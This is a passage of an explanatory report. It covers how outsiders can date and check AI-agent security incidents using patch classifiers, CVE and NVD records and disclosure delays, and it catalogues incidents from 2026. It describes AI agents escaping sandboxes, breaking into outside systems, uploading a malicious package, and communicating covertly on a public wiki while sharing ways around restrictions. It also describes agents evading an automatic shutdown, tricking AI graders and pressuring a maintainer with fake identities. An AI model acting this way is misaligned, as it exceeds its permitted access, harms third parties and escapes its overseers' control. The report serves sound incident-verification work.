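| GPT-4o agent tested by Han and colleagues | At most 100 | 1,426 | At most 7% |
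| Best code-only model trained by Loose and colleagues | At most 20 | 50 | At most 29% |

The last tool has the best precision because it flags so little, but it misses at least 80 of the 100 fixes. Finding more of them would mean accepting more false alarms.

The assumption of constant rates doesn't always hold. GraphSPD's precision on four real projects was 64 per cent overall, eight times the figure in the table. It wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of the changes in the four projects, compared with 5 per cent on PatchDB. Fixes may also have been more common in those projects than one in 100.

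Nobody knows what share of code changes are security fixes, and estimates vary widely. The GraphSPD paper puts it at 6 to 10 per cent. In VulFixMiner's data, the median project's share was 0.35 per cent, although that mostly counts fixes for reported vulnerabilities. The invented tool's precision would be between 50 and 64 per cent using GraphSPD's range, but about 5 per cent using VulFixMiner's median. The tool's usefulness therefore depends on the project and on what its users count as a security fix.

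### Compiled programs and hosted services

All the tools described so far need source code. Vendors of closed-source software usually distribute only compiled programs, which are instructions for a processor. Outsiders could read Anthropic's fix to the Claude Code sandbox only because the faulty code was in a separate open-source library.

Comparing two compiled versions is harder than comparing source code. A new release combines all the changes since the last one, without commit messages or separate commits. Software can translate a compiled program back into something like source code, but the translation is imperfect. *StriderSPD* (2026), which presents a tool for recognising fixes in compiled programs, gives an example from the open-source network tool tcpdump. The developers moved an instruction that reads from memory to a safer place in the code. In the translated code, an unrelated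 printing instruction also appeared to have changed, which made the fix much harder to identify.

StriderSPD handled that case by also analysing the program's structure, but it missed a fix that left the structure almost unchanged and had trouble with another spread across several functions. *BinGo* (2023), which describes an earlier tool, notes that the tool's predecessors also missed subtle changes because they reduced each statement to a few statistics.

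General-purpose code models have also struggled with this task. *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection* (Li, 2025) tested 19 of them on a dataset of 19,448 compiled changes. Without special training, the models could not accurately identify the security fixes, and advanced prompting did not make up for their lack of relevant knowledge.

Researchers can check a tool's results against the source code for an open-source program like tcpdump, but not for a closed-source product. The tool's accuracy on compiled open-source programs may therefore not carry over to commercial ones.

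Some outsiders can't even get the compiled program and see only a version number and a date. From these they can tell that the vendor released something, but not what changed. For example, nobody could have worked out from the version numbers of JFrog's summer releases which one fixed the token flaw.

Outsiders can't compare versions of software that a company never distributes, such as the Hugging Face service that OpenAI's agents broke into. A company can also respond to an attack without changing any code. OpenAI did this when it removed the shared login from its Artifactory server, which no classifier could have detected from code.

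### From a fix to an incident

Suppose one of the 100 fixes in the earlier example followed an AI-agent incident. Even a perfect classifier would only narrow the search to those 100 fixes, each with a 1 per cent chance of being the relevant one. Each change flagged by the invented tool would have about a 0.14 per cent chance, and the tool would have a one-in-five chance of missing the relevant fix.

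Better models would still not show whether a fix followed an attack. These classifiers are trained to detect whether a change removes a vulnerability, and the same few lines of code can remove it whether an agent exploited it or an employee noticed it during a routine review. None of these studies tried to make that distinction. To train a classifier to make it, researchers would need many examples of fixes known to have followed incidents, and public evidence of exploitation is rare.

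An outsider who correctly identified every security fix could still be unable to tell which ones were connected to an AI-agent incident. JFrog published 38 advisories on two days in July and August 2026. Three can be matched to flaws described in OpenAI's account of what its agents did, but nothing in the advisories distinguishes those three from the other 35.

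## How late and how complete are vulnerability databases?

An outsider who starts from a published advisory depends on the record being timely and correct, but doesn't have to recognise a silent fix. For open-source software, a fix typically appears in the public code a few weeks before the CVE record is published. In 2026, GitHub's checks of new advisories fell weeks behind, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) stopped trying to analyse every record. The date of first exploitation, which is the most important one for an incident account, is rarely public.

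### From exploitation to discovery

The only long-run figures come from private data. Attacks in Bilge and Dumitraş's 2012 study lasted 312 days on average, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that they ranged from 19 days to 30 months. Each period ended when the flaw became public, so it may include time after somebody had noticed the attack.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also cite Charrier and Weiner's study of 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023, 97 of which attackers exploited as zero-days. Charrier and Weiner warn that organisations rarely publish the date of first exploitation, and that some give only the month or quarter. OpenAI's account is unusually precise in dating the first use of the token flaw to nine days before staff found the compromise, but no public record can confirm either date.

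### From report to fix

Vendors rarely publish when they learned of a flaw, so the best figures come from publicly reported flaws. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study of public bug reports linked to CVEs, which found that 98.7 per cent of the reports predated the flaw's disclosure in the NVD, by a median of 13 days. That delay includes any time spent on the fix and any further wait for the NVD entry.

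Hasan and colleagues found that 106 of the 593 Maven CVEs they could date fully became public before users could install a fix. For high-severity flaws, the median wait for a fixed version was between 54 and 62 days, depending on the order of the other events. For medium-severity flaws, the median ranged from 2 to 70 days, so developers didn't consistently fix the more serious flaws faster.

These cases overstate the usual delay because the sample leaves out every flaw that developers fixed in time, but they show that developers can take two months to release a fix even when attackers can already read about the flaw. A gap of a few weeks between a private report and a fix is therefore not evidence that a vendor was hiding something, and neither is a shorter one like the nine days JFrog took to fix the token flaw.

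### From fix to disclosure

The standard study of this stage is Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017). They started from the 80,741 vulnerabilities in the NVD on 25 December 2016 and followed links to code changes, which gave them 4,080 fixes for 3,094 CVEs in 682 open-source projects. They found that attackers who watched the public code could often learn of a flaw weeks or months before its disclosure. *The Sound of Silence* reports their overall finding that developers had committed 70 per cent of the fixes before disclosure.

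Li and Paxson estimated each vulnerability's disclosure date from the publication dates of the advisories and other pages that its CVE record linked to, rather than using the record's own publication date.

*PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) took a copy of the CVE list on 22 June 2026 and retrieved fixes for 26,803 CVEs, a much larger sample. The earliest code change came before the CVE record in 97.1 per cent of cases. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that developers of JavaScript packages fixed 83.4 per cent of flaws before publication and 9.7 per cent afterwards, while 6.9 per cent had no fix yet.

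| Study | What came first | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | Code change before the estimated disclosure | 70% |
| Hasan and colleagues | Fixed version before the NVD entry | 82% |
| *Original Sin of npm* | Fix before publication | 83% |
| Tran and colleagues | Earliest code change before the CVE record | 97% |

The 70 and 97 per cent figures are based on different dates, so the rise doesn't show that developers have become more careful. Tran and colleagues used the CVE record's date, which can be later than the first advisory, so more fixes appear to come before disclosure. Hasan and colleagues counted a fix only once users could install a version containing it, which happens after the code change and so lowers the share of fixes that come before disclosure.

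In Tran and colleagues' sample, the median gap between the first code change and the CVE record was 18 days, but the mean was 147 days because a minority of records were very late. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* gives the example of CVE-2018-10757, which developers fixed on 26 April 2015. The CVE record appeared on 5 May 2018, and the NVD entry gives no reason for the delay.

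Other delays have innocent explanations. For CVE-2020-35132, the same study found a public discussion in which the person who reported the flaw didn't know how to request a CVE. Linux kernel flaws also received CVEs late before Linux developers began assigning them in 2024. *The Sound of Silence* cites kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman's estimate that developers had fixed kernel flaws an average of 100 days before the flaws received a CVE.

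### From advisory to database entry

A CVE numbering authority has 72 hours to publish a record after it makes an identifier public, but some records are never published. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* describes CVE-2021-3902, which a bug bounty report made public in October 2021. The CVE entry remained reserved, with no description, so the NVD never listed the flaw. The study also found a CVE from 2009 that was in GitHub's advisory database but not in the NVD. Someone who searches only the NVD could wrongly conclude that a flaw has no public record.

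GitHub's database also has a delay, because after maintainers publish an advisory on their project's page, GitHub's staff review it and match it to the affected packages before adding it to the main database. Only reviewed advisories trigger automatic alerts to projects that use the affected packages. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined all 35,774 reviewed advisories in the database on 23 September 2026.

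For advisories from July 2022 to August 2025 that were first published on a project's page, the median wait for GitHub's review was less than half a day. The median was still 0.4 days in January 2026, but it had grown to 5.7 days by May and 41.4 days by September. GitHub had far more to review, with 10,492 advisories in the database from 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 from each of the previous three years. Segal and colleagues suggest that AI coding agents may be adding to the queue, but they didn't measure this.

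GitHub's staff also tend to review advisories in batches, so advisories that maintainers published several weeks apart can share a review date. Anyone who mistakes the review date for the disclosure date could think that a vendor waited more than a month to tell its users, or that unrelated flaws became public at the same time.

The reserved date in a CVE record is no better a guide to when a vendor learned of a flaw. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), which covers critical flaws from 2009 to 2024, found that the time from reservation to publication varied considerably. Some intervals were short because procedures were efficient, and others because the flaw was already public when it received an identifier. JFrog reserved an identifier for the token flaw 16 days after OpenAI reported it.

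### From CVE record to NVD analysis

New CVE records reach the NVD quickly, but its analysis of them can take much longer. NIST (2026), which runs the database, announced on 15 April that it had been unable to clear a backlog that began in early 2024. It analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. But submissions grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference on the day of the announcement that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

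NIST therefore no longer aims to analyse every record. The NVD's description of its process gives priority to three groups:

- flaws in CISA's catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which staff aim to analyse within one business day
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", a category from a presidential order that includes programs with elevated privileges and programs that control access to data

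The NVD still lists all the other records, but labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate analysis. NIST also moved the backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one, and it reanalyses a changed record only if it knows the change matters. Anyone can request an analysis by email.

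The security company Sonatype measured the effect of the backlog on open-source flaws from 2025 and found that only 36 per cent had a severity score from the NVD. IT Pro's *The CVE system isn’t working* reports that the sample contained 1,552 flaws and that the average wait for a score was more than six weeks. The longest waits were about 50 weeks. Sonatype sells vulnerability data, so it benefits when the free database looks unreliable, but its findings are consistent with NIST's own description of the backlog.

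NVD staff attach standardised product names to the records they analyse, so an outsider who checks an incident account by searching for those names will miss the records that staff skipped. The date of an analysis mostly reflects NIST's workload and priorities, and a missing analysis does not show that the flaw was unimportant or that the vendor withheld something.

The NVD may change further. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August NIST asked for public comments on modernising the database for AI-powered vulnerability research.

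### Changes to the CVE Program

In April 2025, a shortfall in US government funding threatened to shut down the CVE list, Techzine reports. IT Pro's *Security experts claim the CVE program isn't up to scratch anymore* gave March 2026 as the expiry date of the government's contract with MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme. The programme continued past that date and issued new rules in August.

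The number of CVE records has also grown quickly, with the 2026 total passing 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Even at its record 2025 pace, the NVD could analyse fewer than half of these in a year. In September, CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

The CVE Program increasingly relies on numbering authorities to supply the details that the NVD used to add. Its May newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2026), listed 23 new authorities and recognised 261 for adding such details to their records. It also described a trial in which suppliers can add information about how a flaw in someone else's component affects their own products. This could help in cases like the first Claude Code flaw, where the CVE record named a library but not the product that contained it.

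ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. It assigns its own identifiers but takes much of its content from the CVE list, vendors' advisories and CISA's catalog. It would be a useful fallback if the CVE list became unavailable, but an entry that matches a CVE record is usually a copy rather than a second source.

### Errors in the records

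Errors in a record's list of affected versions are the most dangerous for someone checking an account of an incident, because outsiders use the first fixed version to date the fix. If a record wrongly lists a patched version as vulnerable, the fix will seem later than it was, and a flaw the vendor had already fixed could look like a zero-day. The opposite error could make an honest claim of a zero-day look false.

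Sonatype counted 19,945 false positives (versions that CVE records wrongly included) and 156,474 false negatives (versions they wrongly left out). One incorrect range can add dozens of versions to these totals. Expert Insights' *Research Reveals Major Flaws In CVE Program* lists some of the causes that Sonatype identified, including patched versions labelled as affected and older product lines missing from the records. JFrog's records for Artifactory list a separate range for each release line, which creates more opportunities for such errors.

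The developers of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, found that several of their older CVE records listed a fixed version for flaws they had never fixed. They planned to correct the records on 1 June 2026, according to thenote.app's *Reconciling the Past*. The oldest of these CVE identifiers date from 2020, so the errors may have lasted for years.

A correct version number can mislead as well, because the first fix doesn't always work. Li and Paxson found that 7 per cent of security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely and nearly 5 per cent harmed the software in some other way. In Hasan and colleagues' data, developers needed more than one code change to fix 23.9 per cent of the CVEs. A developer and a vendor could therefore give different dates for the same fix, one for the first change and one for the last, and both be right. Beale cites a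 2026 study which found that fixes for other CVEs had introduced 3.2 per cent of Linux kernel CVEs.

Dates in CVE records can be wrong, even when they are given to a fraction of a second. In September 2024, the CVE Program corrected about 27,000 older records that had the wrong reserved, published or updated date. It also warned of errors in about 515 records that MITRE published in May and June of that year. In February 2026, the program spent two weeks standardising dates and expected to modify a significant number of records, so an updated date from that period may reflect only this work and not new information about the flaw.

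MITRE has acknowledged that 87 per cent of its own recent CVE records still have inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). It blames an old system that it plans to retire in 2027. The figure covers records that MITRE publishes as a numbering authority, not those that vendors such as JFrog publish themselves.

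Time zones can also shift a date by a day. *Misc. Record Format fixes*, Brinker's draft change to the CVE format, would require a time zone with every submitted time. Brinker writes that when the time zone is missing, the usual assumption of UTC is "likely wrong".

Outsiders can often recover what a CVE record contained on a given day, because the CVE programme keeps its list in a public GitHub repository, updates it about every seven minutes and releases a complete copy each night. JFrog's release notes have no such history. Published records rarely disappear. *All American CVE Rejects*, by the security company runZero, counted about 40,000 records with 2025 identifiers and found that authorities had rejected only 85 after publication. They had rejected another 1,545 identifiers before publication, typically because of duplicates or other housekeeping, so an identifier that never gets a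 record is not suspicious.

Few CVE records link to a fix, but the links that exist are usually correct. Of the 359,627 records that Tran and colleagues collected, 31,935 (about 9 per cent) linked to a code change on GitHub, and the researchers could retrieve the change for 84 per cent of those. Li and Paxson checked 100 of the code changes in their sample by hand, and all were genuine fixes. Because links are so scarce, a missing one reveals little about the vendor.

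Severity scores are the least consistent part of the records. Sonatype judged fewer than one in five of the NVD's scores for open-source flaws to be correct, but it used its own scores as the standard. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 08/19/2026* (2026) shows that its analysts agreed with VulnCheck, a numbering authority, on 261 of 320 components of the score (81.6 per cent). NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (2026) shows that they agreed with VulDB, another numbering authority, on 227 of 320 (70.9 per cent).

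Some of this disagreement comes from vague descriptions. For one VulDB record, NIST's analysts raised the impact on confidentiality from low to high because the public information mentioned nothing that would limit it. An account that calls a flaw critical and a record that rates it medium may therefore differ only in their assumptions about how customers use the software.

### Why lists of exploited flaws miss private test systems

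The KEV catalog can miss flaws that agents exploited, because CISA can list only what it learns about. To list a flaw, CISA requires a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy for users. A flaw in software that an AI developer built for its own tests would normally have no CVE identifier, so it could not qualify.

For commercial software like Artifactory, evidence of exploitation is hard to get. CISA and security companies learn of it from victims, investigators the victims hire, and sensors such as decoy machines connected to the internet. Those sensors don't detect an agent attacking a server inside its developer's network. The developer may be the only organisation with logs of the attack, and the catalog will not reflect the attack unless the developer tells someone.

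The catalog can cover such attacks, since CISA eventually listed the Artifactory cache flaw that agents had used against OpenAI's systems.

CISA's exploitation marker is even weaker evidence that nothing happened. JFrog's record for one of the flaws it disclosed on 27 July, *Potential unauthorized modification of Artifactory internal metadata* (2026), shows that JFrog published it at 19:44 UTC and that CISA marked exploitation as "none" 12 minutes later. That is enough time to look for existing reports of exploitation, but not to ask customers whether they had seen any. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited this flaw, so the marker may be right.

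A CISA listing doesn't show that anyone exploited a flaw before its disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report that in Bilge and Dumitraş's data, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after a flaw became public. If CISA lists a flaw a month after its disclosure, the evidence may come from criminals who read the advisory rather than from the agent that used the flaw first. The catalog date in NIST's data doesn't help separate the two, because NIST notes that it is the day CISA added the flaw.

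### Which discrepancies are too small to matter

An outsider can usually date a public release to the day. Other events in an incident are harder to date, and many apparent discrepancies are within the normal delay or depend on what the account means by a word like "fixed". The limits in this table are rough judgements based on the figures above and the earlier study by Imtiaz and colleagues, in which a quarter of releases came at least 20 days after the fix entered the code.

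| Date in the account | Date in the records | Difference that means little | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a named version | Release date of that version | 1 day | Time zones |
| "Fixed", with no version | Release date of the first fixed version | 3 weeks | The account may mean the code change or a private patch |
| Public disclosure | CVE published date | 4 days | The 72-hour limit, plus time zones |
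| Public disclosure | GitHub review date | 2 months | GitHub's queue in 2026 |
| Report to the vendor | CVE reserved date | Several weeks | Authorities can reserve identifiers late |
| First exploitation | KEV listing date | Any delay | CISA depends on others for evidence |
| Any event | NVD analysis date | Any delay | NIST's priorities and backlog |

The four-day limit doesn't apply to records that MITRE publishes as a numbering authority, because their publication times may be wrong. It also applies only when the CVE identifier was part of the first announcement. If a vendor fixes a flaw, writes about it and only later requests an identifier, the CVE record could appear months after the vendor's write-up without breaking any rule.

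The order of events is often better evidence than the length of a gap. Suppose a developer writes that its agent discovered an unknown flaw on 1 March, but according to the records, the vendor released the first fixed version on 1 February. An ordinary delay can't explain this, because delays only make records later. The outsider should first check the recorded range of affected versions against the vendor's release notes and, if possible, the code. If the range is correct, the flaw was not a zero-day on 1 March, and the developer's account is wrong on that point.

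Even a gap of a few days can show which event came first if both dates refer to clearly defined events. Anthropic released its public fix for the second Claude Code flaw a week before Guan's report, so the report did not prompt the fix.

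## How did other AI-agent incidents become public?

Outsiders can compare dates and version numbers only after someone has published an account of an incident. At least 12 cases in which AI agents exceeded their permitted access, or tried to, became public in 2026, not counting the break-in at Hugging Face. The organisations running the agents reported half of these cases themselves. No published source appears to link any of the 12 to a release note or a CVE record.

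### A message board on a public wiki

The best-documented case found by outsiders had not been disclosed by OpenAI. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) described about 18,000 posts that AI agents had written on public websites. Most were on DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the past decade. Von Arx heads Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit. The researchers found the posts in late August while searching for signs of unauthorised agent activity, according to Reuters reporting in Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*.

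The agents were looking up information on the web to answer timed questions, usually five per task. An agent had plenty of time for the first question and a long break after it, but very little time for each of the others (65 seconds in one example). Agents that saw a question early could therefore help later agents by posting the answer. They also pooled research and shared ways around the restrictions on their test environment. OpenAI apparently meant them to read the internet but not write to it.

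The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on DSEWiki on 24 May. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed someone was deleting their pages, they began making backup copies.

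Internet addresses associated with OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents stopped editing the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Thirty-three OpenAI-related addresses visited the site on 26 June, the day other agents took control of OpenAI's package server, but the researchers think the two groups of agents were distinct.

The agents' names often referred to OpenAI, but that is weak evidence on its own because anyone can choose a name. About 98.5 per cent of their edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), but many companies rent computers there. The visits from OpenAI's addresses and the sudden stop were stronger evidence. They also suggested that OpenAI's staff had found the message board in June, although the visits don't show what the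 visitors understood.

Von Arx and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. They could read the agents' posts but not their private reasoning, which OpenAI holds, and they could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing. DSEWiki keeps only edits of more than 64 characters, so some deleted pages are lost. Press reports give lower totals, from 15,000 edits to 17,000 posts, probably because they count only DSEWiki or count posts differently. The researchers published their data, so anyone can check their findings.

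The wiki's edit history was unusually good evidence. The site saved and dated edits automatically, and neither OpenAI nor its suppliers controlled it. The wiki also had so little ordinary use that thousands of new posts stood out. Someone searching for security fixes that followed an incident, by contrast, has to sort through thousands of unrelated fixes. But the edit history is not a software record, and most of the activity was editing on an open wiki, which gave software vendors nothing to fix.

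### OpenAI's reply

On the day of publication, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not had a chance to review the report and could not respond meaningfully to its findings. The spokesperson also denied that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI defended its good faith to Reuters by citing its work with outside experts and its disclosure of other incidents.

Advance notice, which is normal for software flaws, was less important here because the agents had stopped two months earlier. With notice, OpenAI might still have corrected mistakes in the report, but it confirmed the central finding the next day. In a post on X quoted by AInauten, OpenAI referred to the "wiki incident" and said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that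 OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework within weeks.

This settled whose agents they were. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks. If OpenAI's staff discovered the message board on 21 June, the company kept the discovery private for 75 days.

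OpenAI's technical report in late August omitted the wiki incident, and so did its 31 August reply to a letter from Congress. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a cover-up. Omitting the incident from the technical report may be defensible, because the report was about Hugging Face and the researchers themselves consider the wiki a separate incident. Omitting it from the reply to Congress is harder to defend if, as Mowshowitz argues, one of the letter's questions clearly covered such events.

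Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also points out that the two sequences of events were closely similar. Earlier publicity might have pressured OpenAI to tighten its controls. But an alert on 27 June had already led OpenAI's staff to the message board on the package server, and they let that evaluation continue.

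On 16 September, OpenAI published the promised rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. The researchers' report had therefore led to more disclosure within two weeks, although OpenAI still decided what to disclose.

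### More websites, and a victim that went looking

Other people began searching for other incidents as soon as the wiki report came out. By 9 September, independent researchers had found at least 12 more websites where agents had posted messages or taken other unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026), which describes the agents only as "seemingly" OpenAI's. The next day, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new sites.

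The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then investigated its own websites. It announced on 5 October that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated, as Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports. The edits were on pages that general readers would not see. The agents also tried to exploit a note-taking tool the foundation hosts, but failed. The foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data.

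Wikimedia also said that heavy traffic from the agents "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. Although the outage was easy to notice, the foundation connected it to AI agents only about five months later, after other organisations' incidents prompted it to look.

Two other cases are less clear. Bot Mutiny reports that in June an OpenAI agent got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that Australia found out from an email. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists a June case in which OpenAI-linked agents reportedly repurposed a restricted link-shortening service at Vanderbilt University. That entry is based on a single report.

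### What the developers reported

After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing records of 141,006 past evaluation runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a model broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

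The models were taking hacking tests in an environment provided by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models used basic techniques on the organisations' systems, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including a security company's malware scanner. A third model stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real.

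Anthropic began the review on 23 July, identified all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The account came out six days after the discovery, but possibly more than three months after the first incident. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. The date a developer found an incident therefore does not reliably indicate when it happened.

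An earlier Anthropic case became public through the system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the model had instructions to try to escape from a restricted environment during a test. It succeeded, reached the internet without Anthropic's authorisation, messaged a researcher and published details of what it had done.

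OpenAI's best-known disclosure of the autumn followed an event on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured network service and contacted an outside chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half hours more. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that the company linked the pause to this event in its incident report.

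The news was public by 26 September, within six days. OpenAI's new framework may have sped up the disclosure, but stopping its most important training work would also have been hard to keep secret. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, gave more detail about its containment measures.

The same announcement shows how easily a reader could connect an incident to the wrong flaw. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) covers both the September event, which involved a misconfiguration, and CVE-2026-111497, a critical flaw in the widely used data-compression library Brotli. OpenAI's agents discovered the Brotli flaw during a later campaign of deliberate attacks on OpenAI's own test environments. Someone who saw only the dates and OpenAI's connection to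 both might wrongly conclude that the model had escaped through Brotli.

OpenAI disclosed more cases in November. In *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, Kovacs (2026) reported on 6 November that one internal model had tried to reach the internet from its sandbox and that another, in a case that did not concern access, had tried to trick AI graders.

Developers' first accounts can also be incomplete. In late August, both OpenAI and Anthropic published longer reports on their summer incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes these reports as admissions that the incidents had gone further than the companies first reported.

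### What outside testers reported

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. That means 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent) included an unsanctioned action, compared with 1 of the 35 with Sol. These rates are not estimates of how the models behave in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear that the task had no permitted solution.

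In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It does not call the incident an escape, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access.

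AISI published its account in early August, after working with GitHub to remove what the agent had left on the site. This was a sensible precaution, but it also removed public evidence that outsiders could have compared with AISI's account.

The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also became public through a tester. The US research firm Frontier Security announced in early August that the model had escaped a test environment built with AISI's software, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. The model reached GitHub, but Insurance Journal (2026) notes that this case, unlike the US ones, did not involve hacking an outside institution.

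eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible". AISI said users of Inspect, its free testing software, were responsible for configuring it. Frontier said it had not intentionally enabled internet access. Both statements could be true if Frontier left a route to the internet open by mistake. The disagreement matters for public records because a flaw in Inspect would call for a fix that anyone could read, while a mistake in Frontier's settings would not.

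### The Meta case, from unnamed sources

The press was first to report an incident at Meta. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited unnamed people who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a test, broken into another company and changed its internal systems. They blamed an error in setting up the test environment and said that Meta had worked with Irregular, the company involved in Anthropic's incidents.

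Meta then confirmed much of this in a statement quoted by Shepparton News. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had exploited a vulnerability in "a third-party service". According to Channelwise, Irregular described the cause as a basic configuration error, not a sandbox escape or a sophisticated attack. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the company's disclosure to 5 August.

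Nobody outside the companies can tell whether Meta would have announced the incident without the press report. Meta's statement named neither the victim nor the service, so readers had no product to look up in a vulnerability database. The press report and the statement agree about the misconfiguration, but they corroborate each other only to a limited extent because the report's unnamed sources may have learned of it from Meta or Irregular.

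### The cases side by side

The table gives one row to each case, although some cases include several incidents.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | By early April 2026 | By 10 April | Developer | Tech Newsday, citing the system card |
| Three Anthropic incidents | From April | 30 July | Developer | Anthropic |
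| OpenAI training escape | 20 September | By 26 September | Developer | TechSpot, citing OpenAI's report |
| OpenAI sandbox attempt | Before 6 November | By 6 November | Developer | Kovacs |
| AISI hacking challenge | 25–28 July | Early August | Outside tester | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | By early August | Early August | Outside tester | The Standard |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Before 5 August | By 5 August | Press | Mann |
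| DSEWiki | 24 May–2 July | 4 September | Outside researchers | Von Arx and colleagues |
| At least 12 more websites | Unclear | By 9 September | Outside researchers | Nolan |
| Wikimedia | At least partly in May | 5 October | Victim | Bot Mutiny |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | By 6 October | Unclear | Bot Mutiny |
| Vanderbilt link shortener | June | Unclear | Unclear | AI Incident Database |

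Developers disclosed four of the 12 cases, outside testers disclosed two, outside researchers two, the press one and a victim one. It is unclear how the other two became public. Outside researchers would account for a larger share if websites or victims were counted instead of cases, because they found over a dozen affected sites. The Vanderbilt service may be one of those sites, which would reduce the number of separate cases.

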